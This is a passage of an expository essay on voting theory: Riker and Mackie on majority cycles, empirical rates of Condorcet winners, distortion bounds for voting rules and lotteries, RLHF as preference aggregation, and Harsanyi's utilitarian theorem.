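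Riker's other argument was that people can manipulate any voting rule, by controlling the agenda or by voting insincerely. An observer sees only the ballots and the result, and can't be sure that honest votes on a fair agenda would have produced the same winner. For Riker, this meant that a populist couldn't simply pick a rule, such as the Borda count, and call its winner the popular will.

Riker still supported elections, for a more modest reason that he called liberal. Elections let voters remove officials, and the threat of removal discourages oppression and corruption, whether or not the result expresses anything the voters share.

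Mackie's *Democracy Defended*, first published in 2003, is a book-length reply. He recalls asking an acquaintance who knew China well about the student democracy movement there. The acquaintance answered that Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be arbitrary and meaningless, and that China needed a paternalistic dictatorship. Riker didn't argue for dictatorship, and Arrow's theorem doesn't support it.

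Mackie's central argument disputes Riker's premise that cycles and manipulation are normal features of politics. Riker needed that premise because his case required more than the theoretical possibility of a cycle. Ingham (2013) describes this challenge to the factual premise as the main line of response to Riker. Mackie also rejects independence as a test of a reasonable rule, and he accuses Riker of fallaciously concluding that because people sometimes can't tell whether a result was manipulated, they never can.

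He also applies Riker's scepticism to Riker's own alternative. If results are meaningless, voters remove officials at random, and officials who expect that have no reason to behave well. Dowding thinks Riker's alternative can survive this objection, because arbitrary does not mean random. Elections will still discipline politicians as long as bad ones are more likely to lose office than good ones.

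Reviewers were divided over *Democracy Defended*. Dowding calls it a powerful indictment of the way scholars repeat poorly founded empirical claims that suit a prevailing opinion, but finds it less convincing about where Riker's theory goes wrong. Hinich (2005) complains that the book's interpretation of the formal work is "excessively argumentative".

Riker was right that rankings do not determine a winner until somebody chooses a rule, but votes can still carry information about what a group wants. In the original town, different rules chose the shops or the square, but none chose the park. The residents could then debate the two remaining options by asking what each rule ignores. In the cycle they would have less information to settle the matter, because for every option there is another that a large majority prefers. How much of Riker's pessimism is justified therefore depends on how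 often real groups have cyclic preferences.

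## How often the most popular option is not the one majorities prefer

Researchers can now use ranked ballots from thousands of real votes to test Riker's premise that majority cycles are common. They can also measure how often a simple poll fails to pick the Condorcet winner when one exists, as it did in the original town. A rule's *Condorcet efficiency* is the percentage of cases with a Condorcet winner in which the rule picks that winner.

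### If every profile were equally likely

Theorists often calculate both rates without ballots, commonly by assuming that every division of the voters among the possible rankings is equally likely. Three options can be ranked in six ways without ties, and 100 residents can divide themselves among those rankings in 96,560,646 ways. The town's original and cyclic profiles are two of these divisions. The chance of a cycle is the share of all the divisions that produce one.

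For very large electorates, theorists can measure volumes instead of counting profiles. Three options can be ranked in six ways, and the shares of voters with each ranking add up to 1, so every profile is a point in a five-dimensional solid. A beats B where more than half of voters rank A above B, and a flat cut through the solid separates these profiles from the rest. A second cut separates the profiles where A beats C. The piece where A beats both has 5/16 of the total volume (Schürmann, 2011, *Exploiting Polyhedral Symmetries in Social Choice*). The same holds for B and C, so a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others, exists in 15/16 of cases and is missing in 1/16.

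Further cuts, for who has the most first choices, show that plurality rule picks an existing Condorcet winner in 119/135 of cases. Schürmann also worked out the rates for four options:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner exists | 93.8% | 83.8% |
| Plurality rule picks it, if it exists | 88.1% | 74.3% |
| A majority prefers some other option to the plurality winner | 17.4% | 37.7% |

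The last row follows from the other two. It combines the cases where plurality rule does not select the Condorcet winner with the cases where no Condorcet winner exists.

The assumption is unrealistic because people have reasons for their rankings, and these reasons make some rankings much more common than others. In the original town, for example, nobody ranked the square last. Profiles in which nobody ranks a particular option last make up none of the solid's volume, so the calculation gives no weight to the single-peaked preferences that Black proved can't cycle.

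A different model has each voter pick one of the six rankings at random, with each equally likely. In a large electorate, the rankings end up almost equally common, so every contest is extremely close. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, note that researchers consider this model highly unrealistic. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, use both models as theoretical baselines to separate the effects of randomness from those of real opinions.

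### How often a Condorcet winner exists

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots. The largest comes from a free website where anyone can run a ranked poll.

| Source | Contests | Share with a Condorcet winner | Average number of options | Average number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 73.6% | 9 | 33 |
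| United States | 538 | 99.6% | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 98.7% | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australia | 328 | 100% | 6 | 48,475 |

The averages for the internet polls cover only polls with a Condorcet winner. Of the 538 American contests, 28 were elections for officers of the American Psychological Association, and the rest were for public office. Only two of the 538 had no Condorcet winner.

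Most countries don't use ranked ballots, but surveys can provide some of the same information. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared the options in pairs. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but the cycle disappeared when they adjusted for groups of voters under-represented in the survey.

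The surveys sampled only about 1,730 voters per election, so Barbaro and Kurella also redrew each sample at random 10,000 times. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the redrawn samples contained a cycle. They also mention a study by Desai and Kalandrakis of 196 parliamentary elections, which found at least one party in every election that lost to no other. That study usually found no party that strictly beat all the others, which seems to conflict with Barbaro and Kurella's result, but the reason was ties rather than cycles.

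Mackie was right and Riker was wrong about how common cycles are in elections. The evidence is less informative about votes on policy. Each party offers one package, so voters in an election never have to rank the many combinations of spending that produced a cycle in Ann, Ben and Cara's majority preferences.

### Why small polls are different

About a quarter of the internet polls had no Condorcet winner, compared with almost none of the elections. Some of that gap probably comes from ties, since two options can easily draw when only a few dozen people vote.

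In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2023) found no Condorcet winner in 14 per cent of the profiles they studied with 30 ballots and 15 options. In more than half of those cases, some option was unbeaten but tied with at least one rival.

Majorities are also less stable in small groups. If 55 per cent of a large population prefer X to Y, a majority will prefer Y in about 28 per cent of random groups of 33 people, but in practically no random groups of 5,000. Each such reversal can turn a consistent order into a cycle, and a longer list of options gives more chances for this to happen. A Condorcet winner must win two pairwise comparisons when there are three options and eight when there are nine. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters whose preferences, like the council's, depend on distance. The chance of a Condorcet winner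 fell from 98 per cent with three options to 59 per cent with 50.

The options in a club's poll also differ from those in a partisan election. According to the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government, voters' preferences in partisan elections largely follow a line from left to right. Preferences for a club's name or the date of its dinner don't follow such a line.

Political preferences only loosely follow a left-right line. In a January 2025 version of their study, Barbaro and Kurella found that each extra point of distance between a voter and a party on an 11-point left-right scale lowered the voter's rating of that party by about half a point. This clear effect still leaves most of the variation in ratings unexplained. Boehmer and Schaar mention an analysis of ballots from Ireland's 2002 general election, in which more than 95 per cent of voters would have to be removed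 before the remaining voters' preferences were perfectly single-peaked. Cycles can evidently be rare even when few electorates come close to meeting Black's condition.

### How often plurality rule picks the Condorcet winner

When opinions fall along a left-right line, a Condorcet winner is more likely to exist, but a poll is no more likely to pick it. Rivals on both sides can take so many first choices that few remain for the option in the middle. This is called a *center squeeze*, and it happened to the square.

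Boehmer and Schaar found that plurality rule's success depends heavily on the kind of data. Most of their "elections" are not votes by people. In one collection, each ballot is a day's ranking of the most-played songs on Spotify in one country. In another, each ballot ranks cities by one of twelve quality-of-life indicators. To make the collections comparable, they drew 500 profiles from each, with 15 options and 30 ballots per profile.

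| Data | A Condorcet winner exists | Plurality rule picks it, if it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Collections with very similar ballots, such as a month of song charts | about 96% | 95% or more |
| All collections | 86% | 88% |
| City rankings | 37% | 46% |

The most popular song one day is likely to be the most popular the next, so the song charts hardly differ and any sensible voting rule picks the same winner, while the indicators of city life differ a great deal. With 30 ballots spread over 15 cities, a city can also win the poll with only a handful of first choices, so the result is partly luck. Using more of each ballot did not always help. The Borda count, which uses the full ranking, picked the Condorcet winner 88 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for instant runoff.

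*An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (Dickerson, Martin and McCune, 2023) examines how limiting the number of candidates voters can rank on political ballots would change the results of instant runoff. A limit of one turns instant runoff into a simple poll, and under that limit the Condorcet winner won 77.2 per cent of the time. This figure is not quite plurality rule's Condorcet efficiency, because of what the study left out.

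Of the 1,171 elections in the study, 1,158 had a Condorcet winner. The study excluded 52 in which the Condorcet winner lost whatever the limit on rankings, since they could not be used to test its effect. Plurality rule failed in all 52, so including them lowers its success rate to about 74 per cent. Instant runoff with full rankings missed the Condorcet winner in those 52 elections and seven others, for a success rate of about 95 per cent on the same ballots.

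Dickerson and colleagues also excluded every election in which one candidate was the first choice of more than half the voters. Such a candidate is always both the plurality winner and the Condorcet winner, so leaving these elections out makes plurality rule look worse than it is across all elections. If half of all elections had a majority winner, a success rate of 74 per cent in the other half would mean 87 per cent overall. Most of the sample comes from Scottish wards that elect several councillors at once. Parties there often run more than one candidate, which splits first choices in a way that a single-seat contest might not.

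Barbaro and Kurella's discussion paper avoids some of these problems by comparing survey rankings with the votes people cast. The Condorcet winner came first in 79 per cent of presidential elections. In parliamentary elections, the Condorcet winner was the largest party 82 per cent of the time under mixed electoral systems, 68 per cent under plurality rule and 61 per cent under proportional representation. The figure for plurality rule is based on only 26 elections, so it could easily be off by 15 points.

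The Dutch party Democrats 66 was the Condorcet winner in 2010, although it won only 7 per cent of the vote and was the sixth-largest party. In Switzerland in 2011, the People's Party won the most votes, but according to the survey rankings, it would have lost to every other party head to head. Being the largest party matters less under proportional representation because parties usually have to form coalitions. The Condorcet winner joined the government after about nine in ten of these proportional elections.

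### Four American elections

Todd and Volić examine four American instant-runoff elections. In two of them, instant runoff failed to elect the Condorcet winner, and the other two had no Condorcet winner.

| Election | Most first choices | Instant runoff winner | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Burlington, Vermont, 2009 | Kurt Wright | Bob Kiss | Andy Montroll |
| US House special election, Alaska, August 2022 | Mary Peltola | Mary Peltola | Nick Begich |
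| Minneapolis city council, Ward 2, 2021 | Robin Wonsley Worlobah | Robin Wonsley Worlobah | None |
| Oakland school board, District 4, 2022 | Nick Resnick | Mike Hutchinson | None |

In Burlington, three ways of counting the same ballots gave three different winners. Wright, a Republican, had the most first-choice votes. Kiss, the Progressive mayor, won the instant runoff. A majority preferred Montroll, a Democrat, to each of them.

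Alaska's election closely resembled the town's. Peltola, a Democrat, faced two Republicans, Begich and Sarah Palin. Begich had the fewest first-choice votes, so he was eliminated first, although he would have beaten either opponent head to head. McCune and Wilson point out that with three candidates, instant runoff can miss a Condorcet winner only by eliminating that candidate first. A Condorcet winner who survives the first elimination wins the head-to-head contest that follows.

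After two of the five candidates in Minneapolis were eliminated, Yusra Arab had 3,236 votes, Worlobah had 2,879 and Cam Gordon had 2,800. Gordon was eliminated next, and Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. But head-to-head, Gordon would have beaten Worlobah by 73 votes and Arab would have beaten Gordon by 225, so the three formed a cycle in which each would lose to one of the others.

That cycle would have disappeared if ten of Worlobah's 4,056 voters had preferred Arab, who would then have been the Condorcet winner. In addition, 822 of Gordon's supporters ranked neither finalist, so their ballots didn't count in a final decided by 19 votes. The ballots don't show whether the cycle would have survived if those voters had ranked one of them.

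Oakland's cycle was also close. Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557 votes, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. If 24 of the voters who preferred Manigo to Hutchinson had preferred Hutchinson instead, he would have been the Condorcet winner. The county first declared Resnick elected because of a counting error, and later found that Hutchinson had won. Hutchinson's official margin over Resnick was 256 votes rather than 299, a kind of difference that can arise because election offices and researchers don't always treat ballots with skipped or repeated rankings the same way.

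### What the ballots don't show

Ballots contain no information about options that weren't on them. If Begich had stayed out of the Alaskan race, Peltola would have beaten Palin, and the election would have counted as a success for plurality rule even though the voters were the same. Parties and primaries remove many candidates before the general election, and some of those candidates might have beaten everyone who remained.

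Voters may also rank candidates tactically. Dickerson and colleagues give the example of Minneapolis, where people can rank only three candidates. A voter who thinks none of their three favourites can win may instead list three candidates with better chances. Most estimates of how often plurality rule succeeds have a similar problem, because they treat first choices on ranked ballots as votes in a simple poll. In a real poll, some of Palin's supporters might have switched to Begich, the Condorcet winner, to stop Peltola. Some of Begich's supporters might equally have abandoned him because he was in third place.

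Many voters don't rank every candidate. According to McCune and Wilson, 35 per cent of American ranked-choice ballots typically name only one candidate. Researchers usually treat the unranked candidates as tied for last, but the voter may have had a clear preference among them.

Finally, ballots can't measure how much each miss mattered. A Condorcet winner can have the lowest total utility, as the square did when second choices were worth only 1, so some of plurality rule's misses may have left the group better off and others much worse off.

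## How much welfare is lost when only rankings are known

We can use ranked ballots to work out the most welfare a group could have lost by picking the wrong option, but not how much it actually lost. The computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this limit, called distortion, in 2006. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys the research that followed.

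Write SW(x) for the welfare of option x, and f(R) for the option that rule f picks from the profile R. Then

distortion(f) = the largest possible value of SW(best option) / SW(f(R)),

where the search covers every profile R and all the utilities that could have produced it. A rule with a distortion of 1 always finds the best option. With a distortion of 4, the group might get only a quarter of the welfare it could have had.

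The measure needs some limit on utilities, because otherwise one resident could value the park a million times more than anyone else values anything, and the rankings wouldn't show it. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* that rankings carry little information about welfare without such a limit. Theorists therefore usually assume that each person's utilities are zero or more and add up to 1. One person may still put the whole 1 on the park while another values every option equally.

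### A defence of the simple poll

Under this assumption, plurality rule has a distortion of at most m², where m is the number of options. Suppose n people vote. The winner must have at least n/m first choices, because otherwise the first choices would add up to fewer than n. Each of those supporters values the winner at 1/m or more, since a person's favourite can't be worth less than the average of their m utilities. The winner's welfare is therefore at least n/m × 1/m = n/m². No option can have a welfare above n, which is m² times this minimum.

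With three options, that gives a limit of 9, but the actual limit is 5.5. Suppose X, Y and Z have 30 first choices each and X wins the tie-break. X's supporters barely care which option wins and value each at 1/3. Y's supporters value Y at 1 and the others at 0, while Z's supporters value Z and Y at 1/2 each. X then has a welfare of 10, while Y has 10 + 30 + 15 = 55, or 5.5 times as much.

As the list of options grows, no rule that always picks a single option from the rankings can guarantee much better than a loss of up to four fifths of the welfare. Suppose 1,000 people rank 12 options. Ten of the options get 100 first choices each. The other two, V and W, get none, but 500 people rank V second and the other 500 rank W second. If the rule picks V or W, the winner may be worth nothing to anybody, because everyone may value only their first choice.

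So the rule should pick one of the ten, say P, whose supporters all rank W second. It is possible that those 100 people value all 12 options equally and that nobody else values P at all, which gives P a welfare of 8.3. The 500 people who rank V second may value it at 1/2 each. Together with the 8.3 from P's supporters, this gives V about 258, or 31 times as much as P. With m options, the same construction gives a ratio of roughly m²/4. Plurality rule is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible rule of this kind.

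Neither the Borda count nor any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner has such a guarantee. Suppose 40 people rank A first, 35 rank C first and 25 rank D first, and all of them rank B second. B beats every rival head to head and wins the Borda count. If everybody values only their first choice, electing B gives the group zero welfare, and the distortion is infinite.

The town's profile is less extreme, but the shops still have a less bad worst case than the square. The shops do worst if their 40 supporters value all three options equally, the 35 park supporters value the park and the square at 1/2 each, and the other 25 residents want only the square. The square is then worth 4.2 times as much as the shops. The square does worst if its 25 supporters are indifferent and everyone else wants only their first choice, which makes the shops worth 5.8 times as much as the square. The square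 looked safer in the earlier comparison because that comparison assumed a second choice was worth the same to everybody, which excluded cases where some residents are indifferent and others care a great deal.

### Choosing by lottery

A group can improve its worst case by choosing at random. Suppose two options tie in a vote and one is picked as the winner. The winner's supporters may value both options at 1/2, while the other side values the loser at 1 and the winner at 0. The loser would then have given three times as much total welfare, and picking either option outright risks this outcome. A coin toss gives an average welfare halfway between the two, which lowers the ratio of the best option's welfare to the group's expected welfare from 3 to 1.5.

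With many options the gain is much larger, but a lottery still has limits. Suppose 1,000 people choose among 100 options, and ten of the options have 100 first choices each. Any lottery must give at least one of those ten a chance of 10 per cent or less. If that option's supporters want nothing else, and everyone else is indifferent among all 100 options, choosing it produces a welfare of 109. The lottery produces an average of at most 19, with at most 10 from the supporters and 9 from everyone else.

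In general, the loss grows at least in proportion to the square root of m, the number of options. Craig Boutilier and colleagues proved this in 2015 and found a rule that nearly matched this bound. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues closed the gap with a lottery built on small committees of options. They chose the committees so that as many people as possible would rank at least one of the included options highly. They reasoned that a rule that neglects a large group's favourites will lose a lot of welfare if that group turns out to care most about the outcome.

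Rates of growth matter less to a group with four options than actual numbers do. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, calculated them for short lists. They considered rules that award a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot, and then either elect the option with the most points or draw a winner with chances proportional to points:

| Options | Best points rule, most points wins | Best points rule, winner drawn by lot | No lottery of any kind can beat |
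|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.87 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 2.19 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 2.47 | 2.30 |

For three options, the best "most points wins" rule their search found was plurality itself.

They also show how to find the best lottery for one particular set of ballots. This is difficult because infinitely many utilities fit any ranking. They prove that the worst case always has a simple form, in which each person values their top few options equally and the rest at zero. With three options, that leaves only three possibilities per person. A computer can then find the lottery whose worst ratio is lowest by solving a set of linear inequalities. Their program handled simulated elections with 1,000 voters and 60 options in under two and a half minutes.

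For the town, this method gives the shops a 37 per cent chance, the square 36 per cent and the park 27 per cent. Its distortion is 1.8, compared with 4.2 for simply building the shops.

Few towns would accept that lottery. It has a more than one in four chance of choosing the park, which 65 residents rank last, and its guarantee applies to the average over many draws, but the town will build only once. The lottery also loses welfare in ordinary cases. If everyone values their second choice halfway between their first and their last, the lottery yields 82 per cent of the best possible welfare on average, compared with 84 per cent for the shops and 100 per cent for the square.

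### When cost is distance

Another way to limit utilities is to treat people and options as points in a space, where a greater distance means the option suits the person less. The space could be a map or a set of political dimensions. Everyone ranks nearer options higher. The only restriction on the distances is the *triangle inequality*, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Distortion is then the total distance from people to the chosen option, divided by the smallest total for any option, in the worst arrangement of points that fits the rankings.

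Suppose 100 people vote between two sites, A and B, which are 2 kilometres apart, and each person prefers the closer site. Fifty live at B, and 50 live almost exactly midway but slightly closer to A. The vote is tied, and A wins the tie-break. The distances to A add up to about 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150 kilometres, three times the total of 50 for B. A rule that breaks the tie in favour of B does equally badly if 50 people live at A and the other 50 live slightly closer to B. Therefore, no rule that uses only rankings and always names one option can guarantee a total below three times the minimum. In either case, a coin toss gives an average total of 100 kilometres, twice the minimum.

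A short argument gives an upper limit on the welfare loss for many voting rules at once. Let O be the best option, W the winner, D the distance between them, and w the share of people who prefer W to O.

1. Everyone who prefers W lives at least D/2 from O, because otherwise they would be closer to O than to W. O's average cost is therefore at least wD/2.
2. Everyone else pays at most D more for W than for O, by the triangle inequality. W's average cost therefore exceeds O's by at most (1 − w)D.
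3. Dividing the second amount by the first gives an excess of at most 2(1 − w)/w, so the ratio of W's cost to O's is at most 2/w − 1.

For a Condorcet winner, w is always more than 1/2, so the ratio stays below 3. A plurality winner may have only 1/m of the first choices, which gives a bound of 2m − 1. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) uses the same steps to bound the total distance from voters to an option with a given share of first choices.

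Vote splitting can push plurality rule to that limit. Suppose nine of ten options sit on the same spot. Ninety people live there and divide their votes evenly among the nine. Ten more people live midway between that spot and the tenth option, one unit from each, and vote for the tenth. If the tenth option wins the ten-way tie, the total distance from the voters to the winner is 190 units, compared with 10 for any of the others.

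| Rule | Worst-case cost ratio |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 2m − 1 |
| Instant runoff | grows with m, at most in proportion to its logarithm |
| Copeland (elects the option with the most head-to-head wins) | 5 |
| Best possible rule using only head-to-head vote shares | between 3.18 and 3.83 |
| Best possible rule using full rankings | 3 |
| Best possible lottery | between 2.113 and 2.125 |

The guarantee of 3 for full rankings was a conjecture until 2020, when Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found a rule that achieves it. A simpler rule, *Plurality Veto*, followed in 2022. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing a point from their least favourite option that still has points, and the last option with points wins. In the town, either the shops or the square wins, depending on the order in which residents take turns,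 but the guarantee holds for any order.

Rules that use only the head-to-head shares can't do as well. Lin and Wang (2026) prove this in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* with an example of 17 options. For each option, they construct an electorate in which that option's total distance from the voters is at least 3.18 times that of the best option. All 17 electorates produce identical head-to-head results, so a rule that uses only these results must pick the same winner in all of them, including the one constructed to make that winner a bad choice.

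*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) nearly settles the question for lotteries. The analysis starts from a game in which one player draws an option from the lottery, an opponent names any option, and a random voter picks the nearer of the two. A lottery that wins at least half the time against every option guarantees a ratio of 3. If the first player may draw two options, the best lottery for the game guarantees 7/3. A further refinement lowers this to 2.1248, just above the proven lower bound of 2.11264. The main ideas in the analysis came from OpenAI's models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

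Such lotteries may give many options a chance of winning, including some that most voters find unacceptable. Seddighin and Seddighin prove that a lottery between just two options can always do better than 3, though the improvement they can guarantee in every election is vanishingly small.

In the spatial model, the square is the town's safer choice. It beats the shops with 60 per cent of the vote and the park with 65 per cent, so the residents' total distance from it is at most 2/0.6 − 1, or about 2.3, times their total distance from the best option. The ratio can be higher for the shops. Suppose the shops, the square and the park lie in that order on a line, each 2 kilometres from the next. If 40 residents live midway between the shops and the square, 25 at the square and 35 midway between the square and the park, their distances total 195 kilometres to the shops and 75 to the square, a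 ratio of 2.6.

The two models give different results because they put different limits on the strength of residents' preferences. When each resident's utilities only have to add up to 1, the 75 residents who rank the square second may get nothing from it. In the spatial model, the 60 residents who prefer the square to the shops must live some way from the shops, so the total distance to the shops can't be close to zero while the total distance to the square is large.

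### Average losses

Worst cases need an unlucky combination. The winner's supporters must be almost indifferent, while its opponents care a great deal. An older line of research simulates many elections and measures the average result instead. Its usual yardstick is *social utility efficiency*:

efficiency = (average welfare of the winner − average welfare of a random option) / (average welfare of the best option − average welfare of a random option).

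A rule that always finds the best option scores 100 per cent, and picking at random scores 0. The random baseline makes this a harsher test than a simple ratio of the welfare achieved to the best possible. When a second choice was worth 8 in the town, the shops gave 71 per cent of the best possible welfare, which was also the average over the three options, so the poll did no better than picking at random and scored 0.

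In 2025 Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit simulated 36 voting methods with people and options placed in a space. Condorcet methods and the Borda count produced the highest average welfare, while instant runoff and plurality rule did considerably worse. So plurality's good worst-case guarantee is a poor guide to how it usually performs, at least if preferences resemble those in the simulation.

Average scores depend on what the simulation assumes about voters. Robert Weber, who introduced the measure in the 1970s, found that majority voting between two options scores 81.6 per cent in a large random electorate, because the smaller side sometimes cares more. When Samuel Merrill rescaled each voter's utilities in the 1980s to give everyone equal stakes, the same vote scored 100 per cent.

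Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023), in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, combine the two approaches. They still require a rule to do well on every profile, but for each profile they average over the utilities that fit it, assuming all utilities are independent draws from one distribution. With two options, majority rule is then best whatever the distribution. A voter's preferred option is worth more to them on average than the other option, and the average difference is the same for every voter, so the option with more supporters has the higher expected welfare.

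With more options, expected welfare is highest when each place on the ballot earns points equal to the average utility of an option ranked there. If every utility between 0 and 1 is equally likely, those averages are evenly spaced and the rule is the Borda count. Other distributions require different points, and a town rarely knows which distribution it has. Gonczarowski and colleagues therefore propose *binomial voting*, whose points don't depend on the distribution. With four options, it awards 15, 11, 5 and 1. If half of all utilities are at least 0.6, for example, it achieves at least 30 per cent of the highest expected welfare.

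The loss can also be large on average. In *Beyond the worst case*, Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) assume that each person values each option at 1 or 0, and that 1s are so rare that only one is expected in the whole electorate. Everybody else ranks the options arbitrarily, so the ballots don't reveal who cares. Every voting rule then does about as badly as a random pick, whose average loss can be as large as a factor of m, the number of options. But when utilities are spread evenly over a range, even a random pick loses at most half on average. Rankings are a reasonable substitute for utilities when most people care to a similar degree, but not when a few care far more than the rest.

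### What the ratios take for granted

All of these measures add utilities or costs across people, which Arrow thought made no sense. The rule that each person's utilities sum to 1 doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes how one person's utilities compare with another's. It gives the same total to someone whose home is at stake and to someone with a mild preference about architecture.

Scaling each person's utilities to sum to 1 also makes welfare depend on how many similar options are on the ballot. A resident who wants only the shops values them at 1. If the developer adds a second version with different parking, and the resident likes both equally, each version counts for only 1/2. The square still counts for 1 to a resident who wants only the square, although neither resident's preferences have changed. Setting everyone's top utility at 1 avoids this, and Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues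 show that their lottery keeps its square-root guarantee under that assumption too.

The spatial model has a similar weakness, because it treats a kilometre as equally bad for everyone. Gonczarowski and colleagues think the model is hard to justify in most settings. Cai and colleagues reply that nobody has to believe in a particular map, because a rule with low distortion does tolerably well on every map that fits the rankings, which suggests that it won't behave unreasonably. They also cite a result that helps readers who object to adding up distances across people. If a rule's distortion is D for total distance, it is at most D + 2 for a wide range of other measures, including the distance for the worst-off person.

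This is a fair defence of distortion as a stress test, but we can infer little from the figures about how much a typical group loses. They also don't determine which rule to use, since plurality is close to the best deterministic rule under one assumption and among the worst under the other. The factor of 3 for two options appears in both models, so even a majority vote can lose two thirds of the available welfare or choose an option three times as far from voters, on average, as the best one. Doing better requires either a rule that picks partly at random or more information, such as how strongly people feel. *Deliberation via Matching* (Munagala, Ye and Zhang, 2026) shows that the outcomes of discussions between people who disagree can also provide that information.

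### AI models trained on pooled preferences

Developers of AI language models face a version of the same problem. In a common method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a single scoring system to all the comparisons as if one person had made them. The model is then trained to produce answers with high scores. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how far the resulting model can fall short of the highest average utility when users disagree.

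In one model, people's choices are noisy. A person whose utilities for two answers differ by d picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where a higher β means more reliable choices. Someone who barely prefers an answer will often pick the other one, so the pooled results carry some information about strength of preference. As a result, the welfare loss no longer has to grow with the number of options.

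Some loss remains because the choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. Suppose β is 5, and 30 per cent of users value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0. The other 70 per cent value Y at 0.2 and X at 0. The first group's preference is five times as strong, but its members pick X 99 per cent of the time, which is not much more often than the others pick Y, at 73 per cent. Y therefore wins 51 per cent of all comparisons, although its average utility is 0.14 and X's is 0.30.

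Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least about β/2. Nash learning, which searches for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, achieves that limit. When nothing else constrains the model, RLHF amounts to a Borda count and has a distortion of at least about β.

In practice, developers also limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under that limit, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, or even without bound for some ways of choosing which answers to compare. Like the earlier results, these are worst cases, and they don't measure how much users of any existing model have lost.

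## Strength of preference and the incentive to misreport it

A group that wants to know how strongly its members feel can ask them to score the options. If every resident had scored the three options from 0 to 10, the square would have had the highest total with second choices scored at 8, and the shops with second choices scored at 1. But the totals are meaningful only if one resident's 8 reflects about the same strength of preference as another's and residents score honestly.

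### Harsanyi's case for adding utilities

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that anyone who accepts a few premises about risk has to judge options by adding up utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set the premises out as follows:

- Each person's evaluation of risky prospects follows expected utility theory. Every outcome has a number, and a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities.
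- The group's evaluation of risky prospects follows the same theory.
- If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group. If it is also better for someone, it is better for the group. This is *ex-ante Pareto*.

Addition follows from these premises, although it isn't in any of them. Suppose Dora and Emil will each get a garden plot that is good, middling or poor, in any combination.

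1. Give each person a scale that runs from 0 for a poor plot to 1 for a good one. If a middling plot is worth as much to Dora as a gamble with a chance *d* of a good plot and otherwise a poor one, her utility for it is *d*. Emil's is *e*.

2. Give the group a scale that runs from 0 when both get poor plots to 1 when both get good ones. Let *w* be the group's value for a good plot for Dora and a poor one for Emil, and *v* its value for the reverse.

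3. Now give Dora a middling plot and Emil a poor one. For Dora this is as good as a chance *d* of a good plot, and Emil has a poor plot either way. By ex-ante Pareto the group is indifferent too, so the outcome is worth *dw*. In the same way, a middling plot for Emil and a poor one for Dora is worth *ev*.

4. Compare two coin tosses. In the "together" toss, both get middling plots on heads and poor ones on tails. In the "apart" toss, Dora gets the middling plot on heads and Emil gets it on tails, while the other gets a poor one. Each person has a half chance of a middling plot in either toss, so the group must value the tosses equally. If *x* is the group's value for two middling plots, then *x*/2 = (*dw* + *ev*)/2, and so *x* = *dw* + *ev*.

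The group's value is therefore a weighted sum of Dora's and Emil's utilities.

Critics can object to the last step because the together toss always leaves Dora and Emil equal, while the apart toss always leaves one worse off than the other. Someone who cares about equality may therefore prefer the together toss, accepting the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but rejecting it for gambles. A defender can answer that neither Dora nor Emil has any reason to share that preference.

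The theorem also does not determine the weights. A group that set *w* at 0.9 and *v* at 0.1 would meet every premise while mostly ignoring Emil. Equal weights require the further principle that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being. This principle makes sense only if levels of well-being can be compared between people.

Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utility numbers describe how people rank gambles and need not measure how well off they are. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, total well-being is the same but total utility is about 3.2. A group could therefore accept all of Harsanyi's premises and still give extra weight to the worse off, a view called *prioritarianism*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with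 Sen but think the theorem is still important because it links a group's attitude to inequality with its attitude to risk.

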